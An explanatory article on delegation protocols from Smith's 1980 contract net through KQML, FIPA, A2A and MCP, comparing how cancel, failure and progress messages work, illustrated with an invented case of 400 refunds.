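# Control and feedback messages in protocols for delegating tasks to agents

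## Delegated tasks and the messages exchanged about them

A delegation protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two parties exchange when one hands a task to the other. Either party may be a person, a program or a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the party that hands over the task the delegator and the party that carries it out the delegatee. In this literature, an agent is a program that works through a task in several steps and chooses at least some of those steps itself. The paper's framework covers delegation from a person to an AI agent, from one agent to another, and from an agent to a person. It distinguishes delegation from dividing a job into parts, because a delegator also assigns authority and responsibility and so has reason to monitor the work.

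A request that takes a fraction of a second needs few rules for control and feedback messages, because the answer comes back before the sender has time to change the request. When work lasts twenty minutes or several days, circumstances can change while it runs, and the two parties then need an agreed way to communicate about it.

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) presents an early design for sharing tasks among networked computers. It distinguishes low-level protocols, which move strings of bits reliably between machines without regard to their meaning, from high-level protocols, which assign meaning to the bits. Delegation protocols are high-level, unlike ordinary network protocols.

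### Roles, message types, order and task states

Singh's course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), describe a protocol by its roles, its messages and the order in which the messages may occur. The example is the Request protocol from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), an association of companies and universities that wrote standards for software agents. An initiator sends a *request*, and the participant answers with *refuse* or *agree*. The participant may omit *agree* if, for instance, it can finish the action before the reply deadline. After accepting, it must send *failure*, *inform-done* to report only that the action is complete, or *inform-result* to report a result as well. All messages about a task carry the same conversation identifier, so two agents with several tasks in progress can tell which one a message concerns.

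Each of the italicised words names a message type, a kind of message whose meaning the protocol fixes regardless of its content. For example, A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for agents built by different companies, has a Cancel Task request that means the same thing to every agent that follows the standard. A client can also write "please stop" in the text of an ordinary A2A message, but the protocol gives those words no special meaning, so whether anything stops depends on how the receiving agent interprets them.

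The names of the two roles vary. Smith called them the manager, who monitors a task's execution and processes its results, and the contractor, who executes the task. In A2A, the delegator is the client and the delegatee is the server, or remote agent. The *Tasks* extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language-model applications to outside tools and data, also uses the terms client and server.

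| Protocol | Delegator | Delegatee | Labels for where a task stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net of Smith | manager | contractor | ready, executing, suspended, terminated; also announced, for subcontracts |
| Request protocol of FIPA | initiator | participant | no list of states; the conditions "agreed" and "refused" |
| Model Context Protocol, Tasks extension | client | server | working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled |
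| A2A | client | server (remote agent) | submitted, working, input required, authentication required, completed, failed, canceled, rejected |

A computer is a manager or a contractor only in relation to a particular task. Smith let any computer in the network take either role and expected most to hold both at once for different contracts. A contractor that splits its task and gives part of it to another computer becomes the manager of that part. With this kind of sub-delegation, a control message about the task may have to travel further than the agent that first accepted it.

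The last column of the table lists task states, which are a protocol's labels for where a task stands. A task cannot leave a terminal state. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), groups the A2A states into active states (submitted, working), interrupted states, in which the agent waits for input or authentication, and the four terminal states. Sending another message to a task in a terminal state produces an error.

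Smith's states were internal records on the contractor's machine, whereas those of MCP and A2A are visible to the delegator and may be most of what it can see. Ghumare explains that A2A assumes the other agent is opaque: the client gets a published description of the agent, a task identifier and the succession of states, but no access to the agent's tools, memory or plan. The delegator therefore relies heavily on the state labels, which can be misread. In the MCP extension, for instance, a task counts as "completed" when the tool has returned a result, even if that result is marked as an error. The extension reserves "failed" for errors in the underlying call.

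### Finding a delegatee, doing the work and closing the task

A delegator must first find a delegatee. Smith called this the connection problem, and much of the contract net serves to solve it. Managers announce tasks, idle machines bid, and each manager awards its contract to the bidder it rates most suitable. A2A handles the problem more simply with the agent card, a published description that a client reads before sending anything. The delegatee then works on the task until one of the parties closes it, because the result is ready, the delegatee has failed or given up, or the delegator has cancelled the work.

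Whether the delegator stays in control depends mainly on the messages of the working and closing stages. By then the delegatee has the task and may also be able to spend money, delete records or write to strangers. Damage from a poor choice of delegatee also occurs at this point, and the delegator can limit it only if the protocol provides a useful message to send.

The stages can overlap. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for A2A tasks, an agent may reject a task when it receives it or later, once it has determined that it cannot or will not continue. A later rejection ends work that the delegator had good reason to think was under way. Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to be able to switch delegatees in the middle of a task, which means searching for a delegatee again. A closed task may also have lasting effects. If a delegator cancels a mailing halfway through, the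 protocol can record a terminal state even though half the letters are already in recipients' inboxes.

### Control messages, feedback messages and control actions

Tomašev and colleagues list events that may require a delegator to step in. Some arise outside the delegatee's work: the delegator changes the objective or adds a constraint, somebody cancels the task, an outside service breaks down or becomes more expensive, a more urgent task needs the same resources, or a security system detects a possibly harmful action by the delegatee. In their view, the last of these calls for immediate termination. Other events arise in the work itself: the delegatee works too slowly, exceeds its budget, produces an intermediate result that fails a check, or stops responding.

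A delegator sends control messages to try to change, pause or end delegated work. The most common is a cancel message, which the delegator uses to request that unfinished work stop. Cancelling does not by itself undo what the delegatee has already done. The delegator can also steer a task by changing its goal, limits or method while it runs. The delegatee sends feedback messages to tell the delegator how the work stands or how it ended. These include notices of completion and failure, questions, and interim reports of progress or partial results.

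Some messages are hard to classify as either control or feedback. A query about a task's state comes from the delegator but changes nothing and only asks for feedback. An answer to a question is harder to classify. Under the Model Context Protocol extension, a server can interrupt a task to ask the client for input, and the client's reply may alter what happens next. But the extension advises servers to ignore replies to questions that are not currently open. The client can therefore influence the task this way only when the server has asked for input, which is not enough for a delegator who has just discovered a mistake.

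Unlike all of these, a control action takes effect without the delegatee's cooperation. For example, an agent might pay suppliers through a bank using a credential issued by the delegator. If the delegator withdraws the credential and the bank enforces the withdrawal, the next payment fails, regardless of what the agent has read or accepted. This may be the only remedy for the unresponsive delegatee on the list above, since a message works only if the delegatee acts on it.

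However, when a delegator uses a control action such as withdrawing access, the agent may learn of it only when a payment fails, and may leave a batch half finished without reporting which payments went through. The delegator will usually still want a feedback message about the state in which the work ended. Controlled delegation, in which the delegator can observe, alter and end the work while it runs, can use both messages and actions. How much of this control the protocol should provide is a separate question.

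### Receipt, agreement and effect

Suppose a delegator has asked an agent to copy 10,000 files to an outside archive, and at noon sends it a stop message. One second later, the agent's server confirms that the message arrived. The agent checks for stop requests only between groups of files, so it reads the message two minutes later, when it finishes the current group, and decides to comply. Some uploads are still waiting in the archive's queue, and they continue for another minute before the copying ends.

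The agent received the stop message one second after noon and agreed to stop at two minutes past, but it kept copying files to the archive until the stop took effect at three minutes past. These are separate events, and one does not guarantee the next. If the agent had been near the end of its list, it might have copied the last file before checking for stop requests. The task would then have ended as completed, even though the delegator had a genuine confirmation that its stop message had arrived.

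Under the Model Context Protocol extension, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a known task, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work" and decides whether and when to honour the request. After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as working, and it may end in a terminal state other than cancelled. The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the request, and need not ask about the task again. A client that does this may receive the acknowledgement but never the outcome of its request.

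In other specifications, the reply comes at a different point in the sequence. An A2A server attempts the cancellation, then returns the task with its updated state, or an error if it cannot cancel the task. A2A explicitly does not guarantee success. Google Cloud's *Method* page on cancelling long-running operations, a general feature of its services, also describes cancellation as best-effort. The client can use a separate query to check whether the cancellation succeeded or the operation completed anyway. In the FIPA standard, the participant answers a cancel by reporting either that the interaction is done or that the cancellation failed. This is more informative than an acknowledgement of receipt, although the standard explicitly does not address the effects of cancelling an action.

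These limits are partly unavoidable, because no protocol can guarantee that a message will always take effect. For example, the work may finish while a stop message is on its way. A protocol can, however, provide separate messages for receipt, agreement and effect, so that the delegator knows which one a reply confirms. Even then, a report of effect is still the delegatee's own account. In the copying example, the archive's list of files, with the time each arrived, would be better evidence than anything the agent sends.

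### An invented case: 400 refunds

In this invented example, an online shop has a list of 400 charges that look like duplicates. The delegator, an agent acting for the shop's finance office, gives the list to a refund agent, which must refund the charges in eight batches of 50. The refund agent sub-delegates the customer notices to another agent, which writes to each customer whose refund has gone through.

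After three batches, the delegator learns that 60 entries on the list are wrong because those customers owed what they paid and are due no refund. The refund agent has already issued 150 refunds, of which 130 are correct and 20 are wrong. Of the 250 entries that remain, 210 are correct and 40 are wrong. Some of the notices about the 20 wrong refunds have reached customers, while others are still in the second agent's queue.

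The delegator now wants to send the following:

- Hold. Start no new batch, but keep the task open and remember where it stands.
- Correct the list. Remove the 40 wrong entries that have not yet led to a refund.
- Continue with the 210 correct entries, without paying anyone in the first three batches a second time.
- Reverse the 20 wrong refunds.
- Recall the notices about those 20 refunds, or correct the ones that customers have already received.
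- Prove it: show which refunds stand, which the agent has reversed, and what each affected customer has received.

Hold, correct and continue are control messages about unfinished work, and their order matters. If the refund agent resumes before applying the correction, the hold has only delayed the work. The request for proof is a request for feedback, preferably supported by evidence that the refund agent did not write itself, such as the payment provider's records.

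The reversal is different because the 20 payments are complete and a cancel can no longer stop them. The refund agent would have to compensate, which means taking a new action to offset the effects of the old one, in this case collecting the money again. It may lack the authority to do so, and a customer may already have spent the money or may dispute the new charge. The notices raise a similar difficulty, but they are handled by an agent to which the delegator has never written. Tomašev and colleagues class an email to an outside party as irreversible and a draft as reversible. A queued notice is still close to a draft, but once a notice has been sent, the best available remedy is a second notice.

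Delay also adds wrong refunds in this case. If the 40 remaining errors are spread evenly through the rest of the list, each batch of 50 contains eight of them. If the refund agent acknowledges a hold at once but puts it into effect one batch late, the shop has 28 wrong refunds to reverse instead of 20.

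## The contract net's messages, 1977 to 1980

The contract net came out of work on networks in which several computers solve one problem together. Smith (1977), in *The Contract Net*, presented it to an artificial intelligence conference as a formalism for controlling such networks. Smith (1978) wrote CNET, a program that simulates a contract net on a single machine. The 1980 paper gave a grammar for the protocol that lists every message type and its slots, which hold particular pieces of information.

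No central machine in such a network keeps track of the waiting tasks and the idle computers. Smith divided the problem of matching them, called the connection problem, into two parts. The first is spreading the load so that processors do not stand idle. The second is choosing which tasks to run at all, because a search for a solution generates many tasks that do not lead to one. An earlier network, the Distributed Computing System, also used bidding, but its bids contained only the amount of free memory on a machine. In the contract net, managers and bidders can exchange descriptions of the task and of the machines that might do it.

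### From announcement to award

Smith illustrated the protocol with a simulated network of sensors and processors that maintains a map of vehicle traffic over a wide area. Computer 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts an announcement for contract 22-3-1. The announcement describes the task and gives computer 25's position. Only computers that have sensors and are in area A may bid. Each bid should give the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The deadline for bids is 17:30 GMT on 28 February 1979.

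Several managers may announce such tasks at once. Each sensor computer ranks the announcements by distance and bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Computer 42 offers three sensors in its bid: S1, S2 and T1. The manager looks for a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. In its award, it instructs computer 42 to use S1 and S2.

The deadline in the announcement applies only to bids. An award has one slot for the contract's name and one for the task specification, but none for a deadline for the result.

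### Messages after the award

Once computer 42 has the contract, the grammar provides five kinds of message for the rest of the work. Each includes the contract's name.

| Message type | Usual sender | Other slots | Required in a basic implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | contractor | result description | yes |
| Final report | contractor | result description | yes |
| Termination | manager | none | no |
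| Information | either | eligibility specification, information specification | no |
| Request | either | eligibility specification, request specification | no |

The last column is based on the asterisks in the grammar, which mark the message types that a basic implementation may omit. Announcements, bids, ordinary awards and reports have no asterisk. A designer could therefore build a valid contract net in which the contractor reports its results but the manager cannot send any message after the award, even to order the contractor to stop.

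The contractor sends an interim report when it has carried out part of the task and a final report when it has completed the task. Both go to the manager by default, but a contract can list other recipients. Computers working on related contracts can also exchange information about the work directly, without going through the manager.

A computer sends a request to get information from another computer, such as the code for a procedure. A manager could presumably use one to ask about a contract's progress. A computer that has the information replies with an information message, but Smith specified no reply for a computer that lacks it. The sender of an unanswered request therefore cannot tell whether the other computer lacks the information or has failed.

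Information messages also carry everything else that a manager and contractor need to tell each other during the work. The protocol gives them no fixed effect. When one arrives, the contractor runs a procedure that a programmer has written for that type of task, or stores the information if there is none. If the manager in the sensor example wants computer 42 to switch from S1 to T1, an information message will do this only if the programmer wrote the procedure to handle such changes. Otherwise the manager has to end the contract and award a new one.

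The vocabulary of the CNET code includes the verbs "suspend" and "change", which would have suited messages about running work. However, the pattern Smith defined there for information messages accepts only an object and its attributes, not a verb. The 1980 paper also allows a manager and contractor to use a private code, which makes messages shorter, but other computers may then be unable to tell whether a message is a correction, an order or a piece of data.

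### Processing states and generator-style control

A new contract stays in the *ready* state until the contractor's processor is free, then moves to *executing*. If the work has to wait for something, such as a report on a subcontract, the contract becomes *suspended* and the computer processes another ready contract. When the event occurs, the contract returns to ready. A completed contract becomes *terminated*, and the computer keeps its record for a time to help the network recover if the manager fails. The fifth state, *announced*, is for subcontracts that a computer has generated as a manager but not yet awarded.

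Smith also used the suspended state for what he called generator-style control. In programming, a generator is a procedure that produces one result, stops with its place saved, and produces the next result when asked. The manager instructs the contractor to send an interim report whenever a result is ready. After each report, the contractor suspends the task and resumes it only when the manager sends an information message telling it to continue.

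This arrangement makes stopping the default. If the refund agent in the earlier example had to report after each batch of 50 and wait for permission to continue, the shop could prevent the fourth batch by not replying, rather than by getting a stop message to the agent in time. The drawback is an extra message and a possible delay after every batch, even those with no errors.

The manager still cannot choose when a pause occurs, because pauses come only when a result is ready and the parties must arrange them before the work begins. The grammar has no message for suspending work in progress, so a manager that discovers a mistake one minute into a two-hour stretch between results can only wait for the next report or end the contract.

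An instruction to continue may also take effect late. The suspended contract returns to the ready state, but CNET's scheduler is nonpreemptive, meaning that it never interrupts one contract to run another. It gives priority to contracts that can resume over those that have not started, but both must wait for the running contract. For example, if the contractor used the pause to begin another contract that needs ten minutes of uninterrupted computation, and the manager's message arrives after one minute, the first task must wait nine more minutes.

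Smith recognised that this scheduler could leave urgent tasks waiting behind less important ones, and thought preemption would be useful. He saw the difficulty as deciding what should justify an interruption and how to express those criteria in the language that all the computers share. He was still working on this in 1980.

### Ending a contract and its subcontracts

A termination message consists of its type and the name of a contract. In the two years after the CNET code, the request and information messages gained a slot for restricting who should respond, but the termination message gained no new slots. A manager cannot use it to give a reason, set a time to stop or ask the contractor to finish its current step first.

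The contractor responds by ending the contract and all of its outstanding subcontracts. It is the manager of those subcontracts and keeps a list of the computers responsible for them, so it can send each one a termination message. Suppose computer A awards a contract to B, B gives parts of it to C and D, and D gives a smaller part to E. A can end all of this work with one message to B, without having any record of C, D or E. However, the order has to pass through every level. If D has crashed, E receives no termination message and may go on computing a result that D can no longer use.

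When a manager ends a contract in the CNET code, the task stops only at its next call to one of the system's functions, for instance to announce a subtask, because it gives up control only at those calls. Until then it keeps running, much as the file-copying agent in the earlier example kept uploading until it reached the end of a group. Stopping a task also takes time in the simulation, which has settings for how long a computer needs to generate a termination message and to process one.

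The protocol has no message for a contractor to confirm that it has stopped. A manager can request an acknowledgement of receipt in the low-level part of any message, so it can learn that its termination order arrived, but not whether the work has ended. A separate high-level acknowledgement is used only for directed awards, which a manager sends to a chosen computer without inviting bids. Smith explained that the manager should be able to tell whether the computer failed to receive such an award correctly or received it and refused, but he did not extend this reasoning to terminations.

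In the 1978 code, the routine for processing acknowledgements is an empty placeholder, so even a refusal of a directed award would have had no effect on the manager. By 1980, the default response to a refusal was to announce the task to the network.

A final report on a subcontract can also arrive after the parent contract has been terminated, in which case CNET ignores it. Nothing more is necessary in the simulation, because an unwanted report leaves no effects to reverse.

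### Failure

The grammar has no message type for failure either. In CNET, a task can put the word "failure" in the result description of a final report, as the code for the N Queens puzzle does. The puzzle is to place N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. Each contractor receives a partly filled board, tries a queen in every row of the next column, and announces a subtask for each board that is still valid. If a four-by-four board has queens in row 1 of the first column and row 3 of the second, every square in the third column is under attack, so the contractor sends a final report of failure.

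That contractor has done its job correctly, since there is no valid square to find. A broken sensor or a program error is a different kind of failure, because the manager gets no answer and the task still needs doing. In the contract net, the programmer has to express this difference in the content of the report.

CNET does not distinguish between reports of success and reports of failure. Whatever a final report contains, the receiving computer counts the subcontract as finished and removes it from the list of work that later subtasks are waiting for. A programmer can supply a procedure to interpret the result, but by default CNET just adds it to the parent contract's results. This works well for a search, where a dead end is useful information. In a job whose second step depends on the success of the first, CNET would stop holding back the second step even if the first had failed.

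A contractor also has no message for withdrawing. Bids are binding, and a computer may refuse only a directed award. Smith considered allowing refusals of ordinary awards, but this would have added at least one message to each transaction. A contractor whose sensor breaks can describe the fault in a report or an information message, but this helps only if the manager's program recognises the description.

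The 1980 grammar has no cancel message for a contractor to send when it cannot complete its task, although some later summaries attribute one to the original protocol. FIPA's later version of the contract net does have messages for failure and cancellation, which may explain the confusion. Other researchers later proposed penalties for contractors that withdraw.

The protocol gives the manager more information before the award than after it. If an announcement attracts no bids, the manager can ask for immediate replies, and a computer can answer that it is busy, that it is ineligible or that it ranks the task too low. The manager can then announce the task again later if they are all busy, or relax its conditions if they are all ineligible. After the award, a manager gets no comparable explanation when its contractor falls behind.

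A computer that crashes cannot send a report. Smith expected the manager to detect the failure, announce the task again and award it to another machine, but he did not specify how the manager would detect it. The low-level traffic can include periodic greetings and replies like those that machines on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, used as status checks. These would reveal a crashed machine, but not one that still replies while its task runs in an endless loop.

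A time limit would catch both, but CNET has no timer for results. It schedules a check for bids when an announcement expires, but a programmer would have to add a similar check for overdue reports.

### Why so few messages were enough

*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 memo by Davis and Smith, sets out the assumptions behind the design. The two were building a complete system from scratch for a single task, and could choose its hardware and software with cooperation in mind. They assumed the computers would be "benevolent", meaning willing to accommodate one another. They treated access control and protection as concerns for a different kind of network, which joins machines with separate and possibly conflicting purposes.

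A manager in such a system has little need to enforce a stop order, because every contractor runs software designed to obey it. But even a cooperative contractor can get stuck or work from a mistaken specification. The CNET simulation is only weak evidence about such cases, because one designer wrote the rules for every machine in it.

Davis and his co-author also expected communication to remain slower than computation, so they wanted computers to spend most of their time computing and little of it exchanging messages. This favoured large, independent tasks with few messages between the award and the result. Losing bidders also receive no notice, because the notices would greatly increase traffic.

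Mistakes in these tasks did little harm. In *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, Smith (1980) used the protocol for heuristic search, with N Queens as an example. A contractor that extends a chessboard produces only another chessboard, so a missed termination message just wastes some processor time. Sensor contracts may last longer, since a traffic map needs fresh data, but they too only collect and process signals.

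This also explains why announcing a task again was enough to recover from a crash. If the first computer failed after finishing half of its boards, the second could start from the beginning and produce the same boards again without harm. But if the refund agent crashed after paying 30 customers in a batch of 50, a replacement that restarted the batch would pay those 30 twice.

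## KQML and FIPA, 1993 to 2002: standard messages for failure, completion and cancellation

Smith and Davis were designing a complete system, but researchers in the 1990s wanted agents written by different groups to exchange messages, which required a common language. A working group of a knowledge-sharing project backed by DARPA, the US defence research agency, drafted the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) in 1993. FIPA standardised its own message library and several protocols in December 2002.

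### Messages as actions

Both languages draw on speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a kind of action. Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" makes a promise by saying so.

FIPA (2002) applied this idea in its *Communicative Act Library*, which defines 22 message types. The two main parts of each definition are the feasibility preconditions, which must hold before an agent sends the message, and the rational effect, which is what the sender hopes to achieve. For *inform*, the sender must believe a statement and must not believe that the receiver already has an opinion on whether it is true. The rational effect is that the receiver believes the statement.

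The sender cannot assume that the rational effect will follow. In an example from the library, Harry, who is planning a barbecue, asks Sally whether it is raining. He can expect her to understand what he wants, but she may be too busy to answer. An agent that receives an *inform* may conclude only that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too. If a refund agent informs a shop that all refunds have gone through, the shop learns only that the agent believes they have. Whether the shop relies on that belief depends on how far it trusts the agent.

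In KQML, too, the meaning of a message depends on the sender's state. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993), in *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, expected agents to have different and even conflicting aims, so they left the receiver free to choose its response. They defined the messages in ordinary English, and *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* later defined them in terms of the agents' "cognitive" states.

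### KQML's control over replies

A query may produce more answers than the agent that asked can handle at once. KQML has five message types for taking the answers in stages. In the draft's example, agent A wants everything that agent B knows about a motor:

1. A sends *standby*, with the query inside it.
2. B replies with *ready* and an identifier for the stream of answers.
3. A sends *next* with this identifier, and B sends one fact, the motor's torque. A can repeat this step.
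4. When A has enough facts, it sends *discard*. It could instead send *rest* to get all the remaining answers in one stream.

Finin and colleagues described *discard* as a courtesy that lets B free the resources it has set aside.

The exchange resembles Smith's generator-style control, except that *standby* controls only the delivery of answers, while Smith's contractor suspends the task itself between reports. *The KQML Language*, an online description, explains that the receiver holds the stream of messages and releases them one at a time. B may have worked out every answer before sending the first. This is harmless for a query, but if a refund agent reported its batches this way, a shop that withheld *next* might hold back only the reports while the refunds continued.

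For tasks that change something, KQML has *achieve*, which asks the receiver to try to make a statement true. In the draft's example, A asks B to bring the motor to a certain torque. B might report success with a *tell* message, but Finin and colleagues noted that this is "not expected". Their sample report also lacks the label that would link it to A's request. B can send *sorry* if it understands a message but has no further reply, or *error* if it cannot understand the message. Neither message specifically means that B tried the task and failed.

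A can withdraw its request by sending *unachieve*, which denies the earlier *achieve*. The definition of *unachieve* has no slot for requesting a reply, so A may never learn whether B stopped. A can also mark the original request as permanent, which guarantees that A will never deny it.

### From agreement to a result in FIPA's protocols

FIPA called its Contract Net protocol a "minor modification" of the original by Smith and Davis. The initiator sends a call for proposals with a description of the task, any conditions and a deadline for replies. The other agents either refuse or make proposals, which can include a price or a completion time. The initiator may accept one proposal, several or none, and it notifies the losing bidders, which Smith's managers did not do. Once the initiator accepts a proposal, the agent that made it is committed to performing the task. That agent closes the task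 with the same messages as in the Request protocol.

A *failure* message names the action and gives a reason. According to FIPA, the delegator may conclude that the action has not been done but was feasible when the participant tried it. The formal definition adds that the participant no longer intends to do it, so a delegator that still wants the work done has to make a new arrangement.

This separates two cases that could look the same in Smith's final reports. A contractor that finds no valid square for its queen has completed its search, so it can report this as a result, while a contractor with a broken sensor sends *failure*.

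A *failure* message need not describe partial work. If the refund agent in the earlier example breaks down after three of its eight batches, it can correctly report that it has not completed the task, even though 150 customers have received refunds. It could mention those refunds in the reason, but FIPA allows the reason to be the constant "true", which gives no information.

FIPA messages can also include a *reply-by* time, the latest time by which the sender "would like" to receive the next message. An initiator could put this time on its acceptance to set a deadline for the result, since the result is the next message it expects. Smith's awards had no slot for a deadline. FIPA's protocol automatically rejects late proposals but has no rule for late results.

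The FIPA standards are inconsistent about which message an agent should send when it agrees to a task and then finds that it cannot do it. One case is *request-when*, which asks an agent to act once a condition becomes true. Under the protocol for these requests, an agent that has agreed but can no longer act sends *failure*, but under the library's definition of *request-when* it sends *refuse*. A delegator programmed from one document might therefore receive a message type it does not expect.

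### When an agent does not understand

An agent can answer any message with *not-understood* to report that it has taken no action on the message and give a reason. This is the only message type in the library that every compliant agent must support, so an agent can comply without being able to process a *cancel*.

In FIPA's protocols, a *not-understood* may also end the whole interaction and void any commitments made in it. The Request and Contract Net protocols have no step for correcting a task between agreement and result, so an agent that follows them strictly may answer a correction with *not-understood*. The delegator then has to find out whether its original task is still running. If several agents are working on a task, FIPA cautions that a *not-understood* from one may not justify ending the work of the others.

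### The cancel meta-protocol

FIPA put cancellation in a meta-protocol, a short exchange that agents can use during any of these protocols. Only the initiator can start the exchange, which it can do at any point by sending *cancel* with the conversation identifier of the interaction to be cancelled. The participant replies with *inform-done* if the interaction is over or *failure* if the cancellation failed.

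The interaction should end "in a manner acceptable to both the Initiator and the Participant". This allows an orderly stop, such as finishing a database update that would be unsafe to leave half done. But the exchange has no message for agreeing on what is acceptable. If the shop wants the refunds to stop at once and the refund agent would finish its batch of 50 first, neither can propose terms.

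The participant also has no message for refusing to stop. Its only negative answer is *failure*, which in the library means that an agent tried to do something and did not succeed. Unless the stated reason makes it clear, the delegator cannot tell whether the participant was unable to stop or chose not to.

A cancel applies to the whole interaction. To remove the 40 wrong entries that had not yet led to refunds, the shop would have to cancel the entire task and send a new request for the 210 correct ones.

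### The formal meaning of *cancel*

The library defines *cancel* in a logic of beliefs and intentions. When agent *i* cancels action *a*, which it had asked agent *j* to perform, the definition is:

```
<i, cancel(j, a)>  ≡  <i, disconfirm(j, Iᵢ Done(a))>

Feasibility preconditions:
    ¬Iᵢ Done(a)  ∧  Bᵢ( Bⱼ Iᵢ Done(a)  ∨  Uⱼ Iᵢ Done(a) )

Rational effect:
    Bⱼ ¬Iᵢ Done(a)
```

*Iᵢ Done(a)* means that *i* intends the action to be done. *B* stands for belief, and *U* for thinking something is probably true without being certain. An agent sends a *disconfirm* message to tell another agent that something the recipient believes, or thinks likely, is false.

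The first precondition is that the delegator no longer intends the action to be done. The second is that the delegator believes the delegatee still thinks, or thinks it likely, that the delegator intends it. The rational effect is that the delegatee comes to believe the delegator no longer has this intention.

The definition does not require the delegatee to stop. FIPA explained that cancelling an action is different even from telling the delegatee that one wants it to stop. A delegator that wants the delegatee to stop should send a separate request, which the delegatee can also ignore.

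The distinction is useful when a delegatee has another reason to continue. If two departments ask an agent for the same report and one cancels, the agent should still finish it for the other. But a shop that has found errors in its refund list wants the payments to stop, and telling the refund agent that the shop has changed its mind is not enough.

The definition also assumes that the action is still in progress or has yet to begin, so it does not cover refunds already paid.

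In an earlier version of the definition (FIPA, 2000), a delegator that dropped its intention had to inform the delegatee. In the 2002 text, the delegator "can" do so. It may therefore drop its intention without sending a message, and the delegatee may keep working on a task the delegator no longer wants done.

The meta-protocol, published as a standard on the same day as the 2002 library, gives *cancel* a stronger meaning than the library does. It means "roughly" that the initiator has lost interest and the interaction should end. An agent built only from the library could receive a *cancel*, update its beliefs and keep working. FIPA also recommended *cancel* for ending subscriptions, but acknowledged that the formal model might not properly capture that use.

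### Gains and losses since 1980

| | Contract net, 1980 | FIPA Contract Net, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | final report | *inform-done* or *inform-result* |
| Task failed | wording inside a final report | *failure*, with a reason |
| Partial result | interim report | no message |
| Ending work early | termination | *cancel* |
| Reply to that message | acknowledgement of receipt only | *inform-done* or *failure* |
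| Pausing between results | by prior arrangement, until the manager sends permission | no message |
| Subcontracts after an early end | contractor terminates them | not addressed |

FIPA gave delegators an explicit notice of failure and a reply to their cancellations. But the protocol defines no message for the participant to send between agreeing to the task and sending the final message. During a two-day task, the delegator cannot tell from the protocol whether the participant is making good progress, has fallen behind or is stuck.

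FIPA's Iterated Contract Net repeats only the bidding, so it does not fill this gap. The initiator can revise its call for proposals in response to the bids and ask some of the bidders for better offers, over any number of rounds. Once the initiator accepts a proposal, the participant again sends only a result or a *failure*, so the initiator cannot change the task in response to the work.

The Subscribe protocol is more useful. One agent asks another for a value, and the other sends a new *inform-result* whenever that value changes. The shop could subscribe to the number of refunds paid and so get something like Smith's interim reports.

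This subscription would be a separate conversation, and the refund agent could refuse it. Ending the subscription would not end the refunds, and the agent would not pause after each report. The reports might also arrive late. The library defines *subscribe* in terms of *request-whenever*, a standing request to act each time a condition becomes true, but doesn't specify how often the agent must check the condition or how soon it must act. An agent that needs such guarantees has to negotiate them beforehand.

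A delegator can also delay the start of a task. An agent may agree to act only once a condition holds, and that condition can depend on a further message from the delegator. FIPA noted that this can keep a contractor waiting until the manager is ready. The shop could request each batch separately and permit one at a time. This would restore much of Smith's generator-style control, but it would take eight conversations, and the shop still could not pause a batch once it had begun.

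### Issues that FIPA left out

A notice in the protocol documents says that each protocol is a pattern for a simple type of interaction and will almost certainly need elaboration. It also says that real-world issues such as "the effects of cancelling actions", asynchrony, abnormal termination and nested protocols "are explicitly not addressed here". All of these could arise in the refund case.

The effects of cancelling include the 150 refunds already paid. The shop cannot learn how many were paid, or which were wrong, from a reply that the interaction is done.

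The two agents send messages asynchronously, without waiting for each other. If the refund agent finishes its last batch and sends *inform-done* just as the shop sends *cancel*, the shop receives an *inform-done* that could mean either that the refunds are complete or that the cancellation has succeeded. The conversation identifier doesn't show which is meant, because the cancel exchange uses the same one as the original task. A programmer can distinguish the two by their content or by adding a label to each message that its reply must repeat, but the cancel meta-protocol does not require such labels.

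Abnormal termination includes a crash. Finin and colleagues had recognised a similar problem in KQML. They assumed that the network would deliver every message, but pointed out that reliable delivery is less useful than it may seem unless the agents are also reliable.

Tasks are nested when one depends on another, as the customer notices depend on the refunds. If the shop cancels the refunds, the standard does not specify whether the refund agent must also cancel the notices.

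FIPA's brokering protocol does deal with failures in nested work. In this protocol, a broker passes a request to other agents and relays their answers. FIPA warned brokers against simply forwarding a *failure* from one of these agents, because that would end the whole brokering conversation while others might still be working. FIPA gave no comparable guidance on passing a cancellation down to these agents.

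Programmers had to handle such cases themselves or use tools that did. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (Lillis, 2012) presented software that tracks agents' conversations. The thesis treats intentional termination, timeouts and inadvertent termination as separate exceptions to the normal course of a protocol.

### Checking definitions based on belief

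*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) repeated a 1998 objection to definitions based on agents' mental states. When different groups build agents that act independently, an observer has no uniform way to determine what each agent believes or intends, and so cannot tell whether an agent is using a message correctly.

For example, suppose the refund agent sends *inform-done*, but the payment provider's records show that ten refunds are missing. The agent complied with the definition of *inform* if it mistakenly believed that it had finished, but violated it if it knew about the missing refunds. The records are the same in both cases, so an observer would have to examine the agent's program, and might not find anything there that clearly counts as a belief. In course slides from 2018, Singh concluded that compliance is "impossible under mentalism".

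The preconditions can also rule out useful messages. If the refund agent believes the shop already knows about every refund, it may not use *inform* to send a final summary for the shop's records. In the slides, Singh describes the rule as requiring the sender to believe the receiver does not already know the content. The 2002 text is less strict, since it does not require the sender to find out what the receiver knows, but it would still forbid the summary.

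FIPA's library uses beliefs and intentions to specify what messages mean, but does not require programmers to build agents that store them. An intention could be implicit in the structure of a simple Java program, for instance. This answers the complaint that the definitions force every designer to adopt the same kind of agent, but it makes compliance no easier to test. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved conformance testing and left it for further work. It also excluded agents that have reasons to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information.

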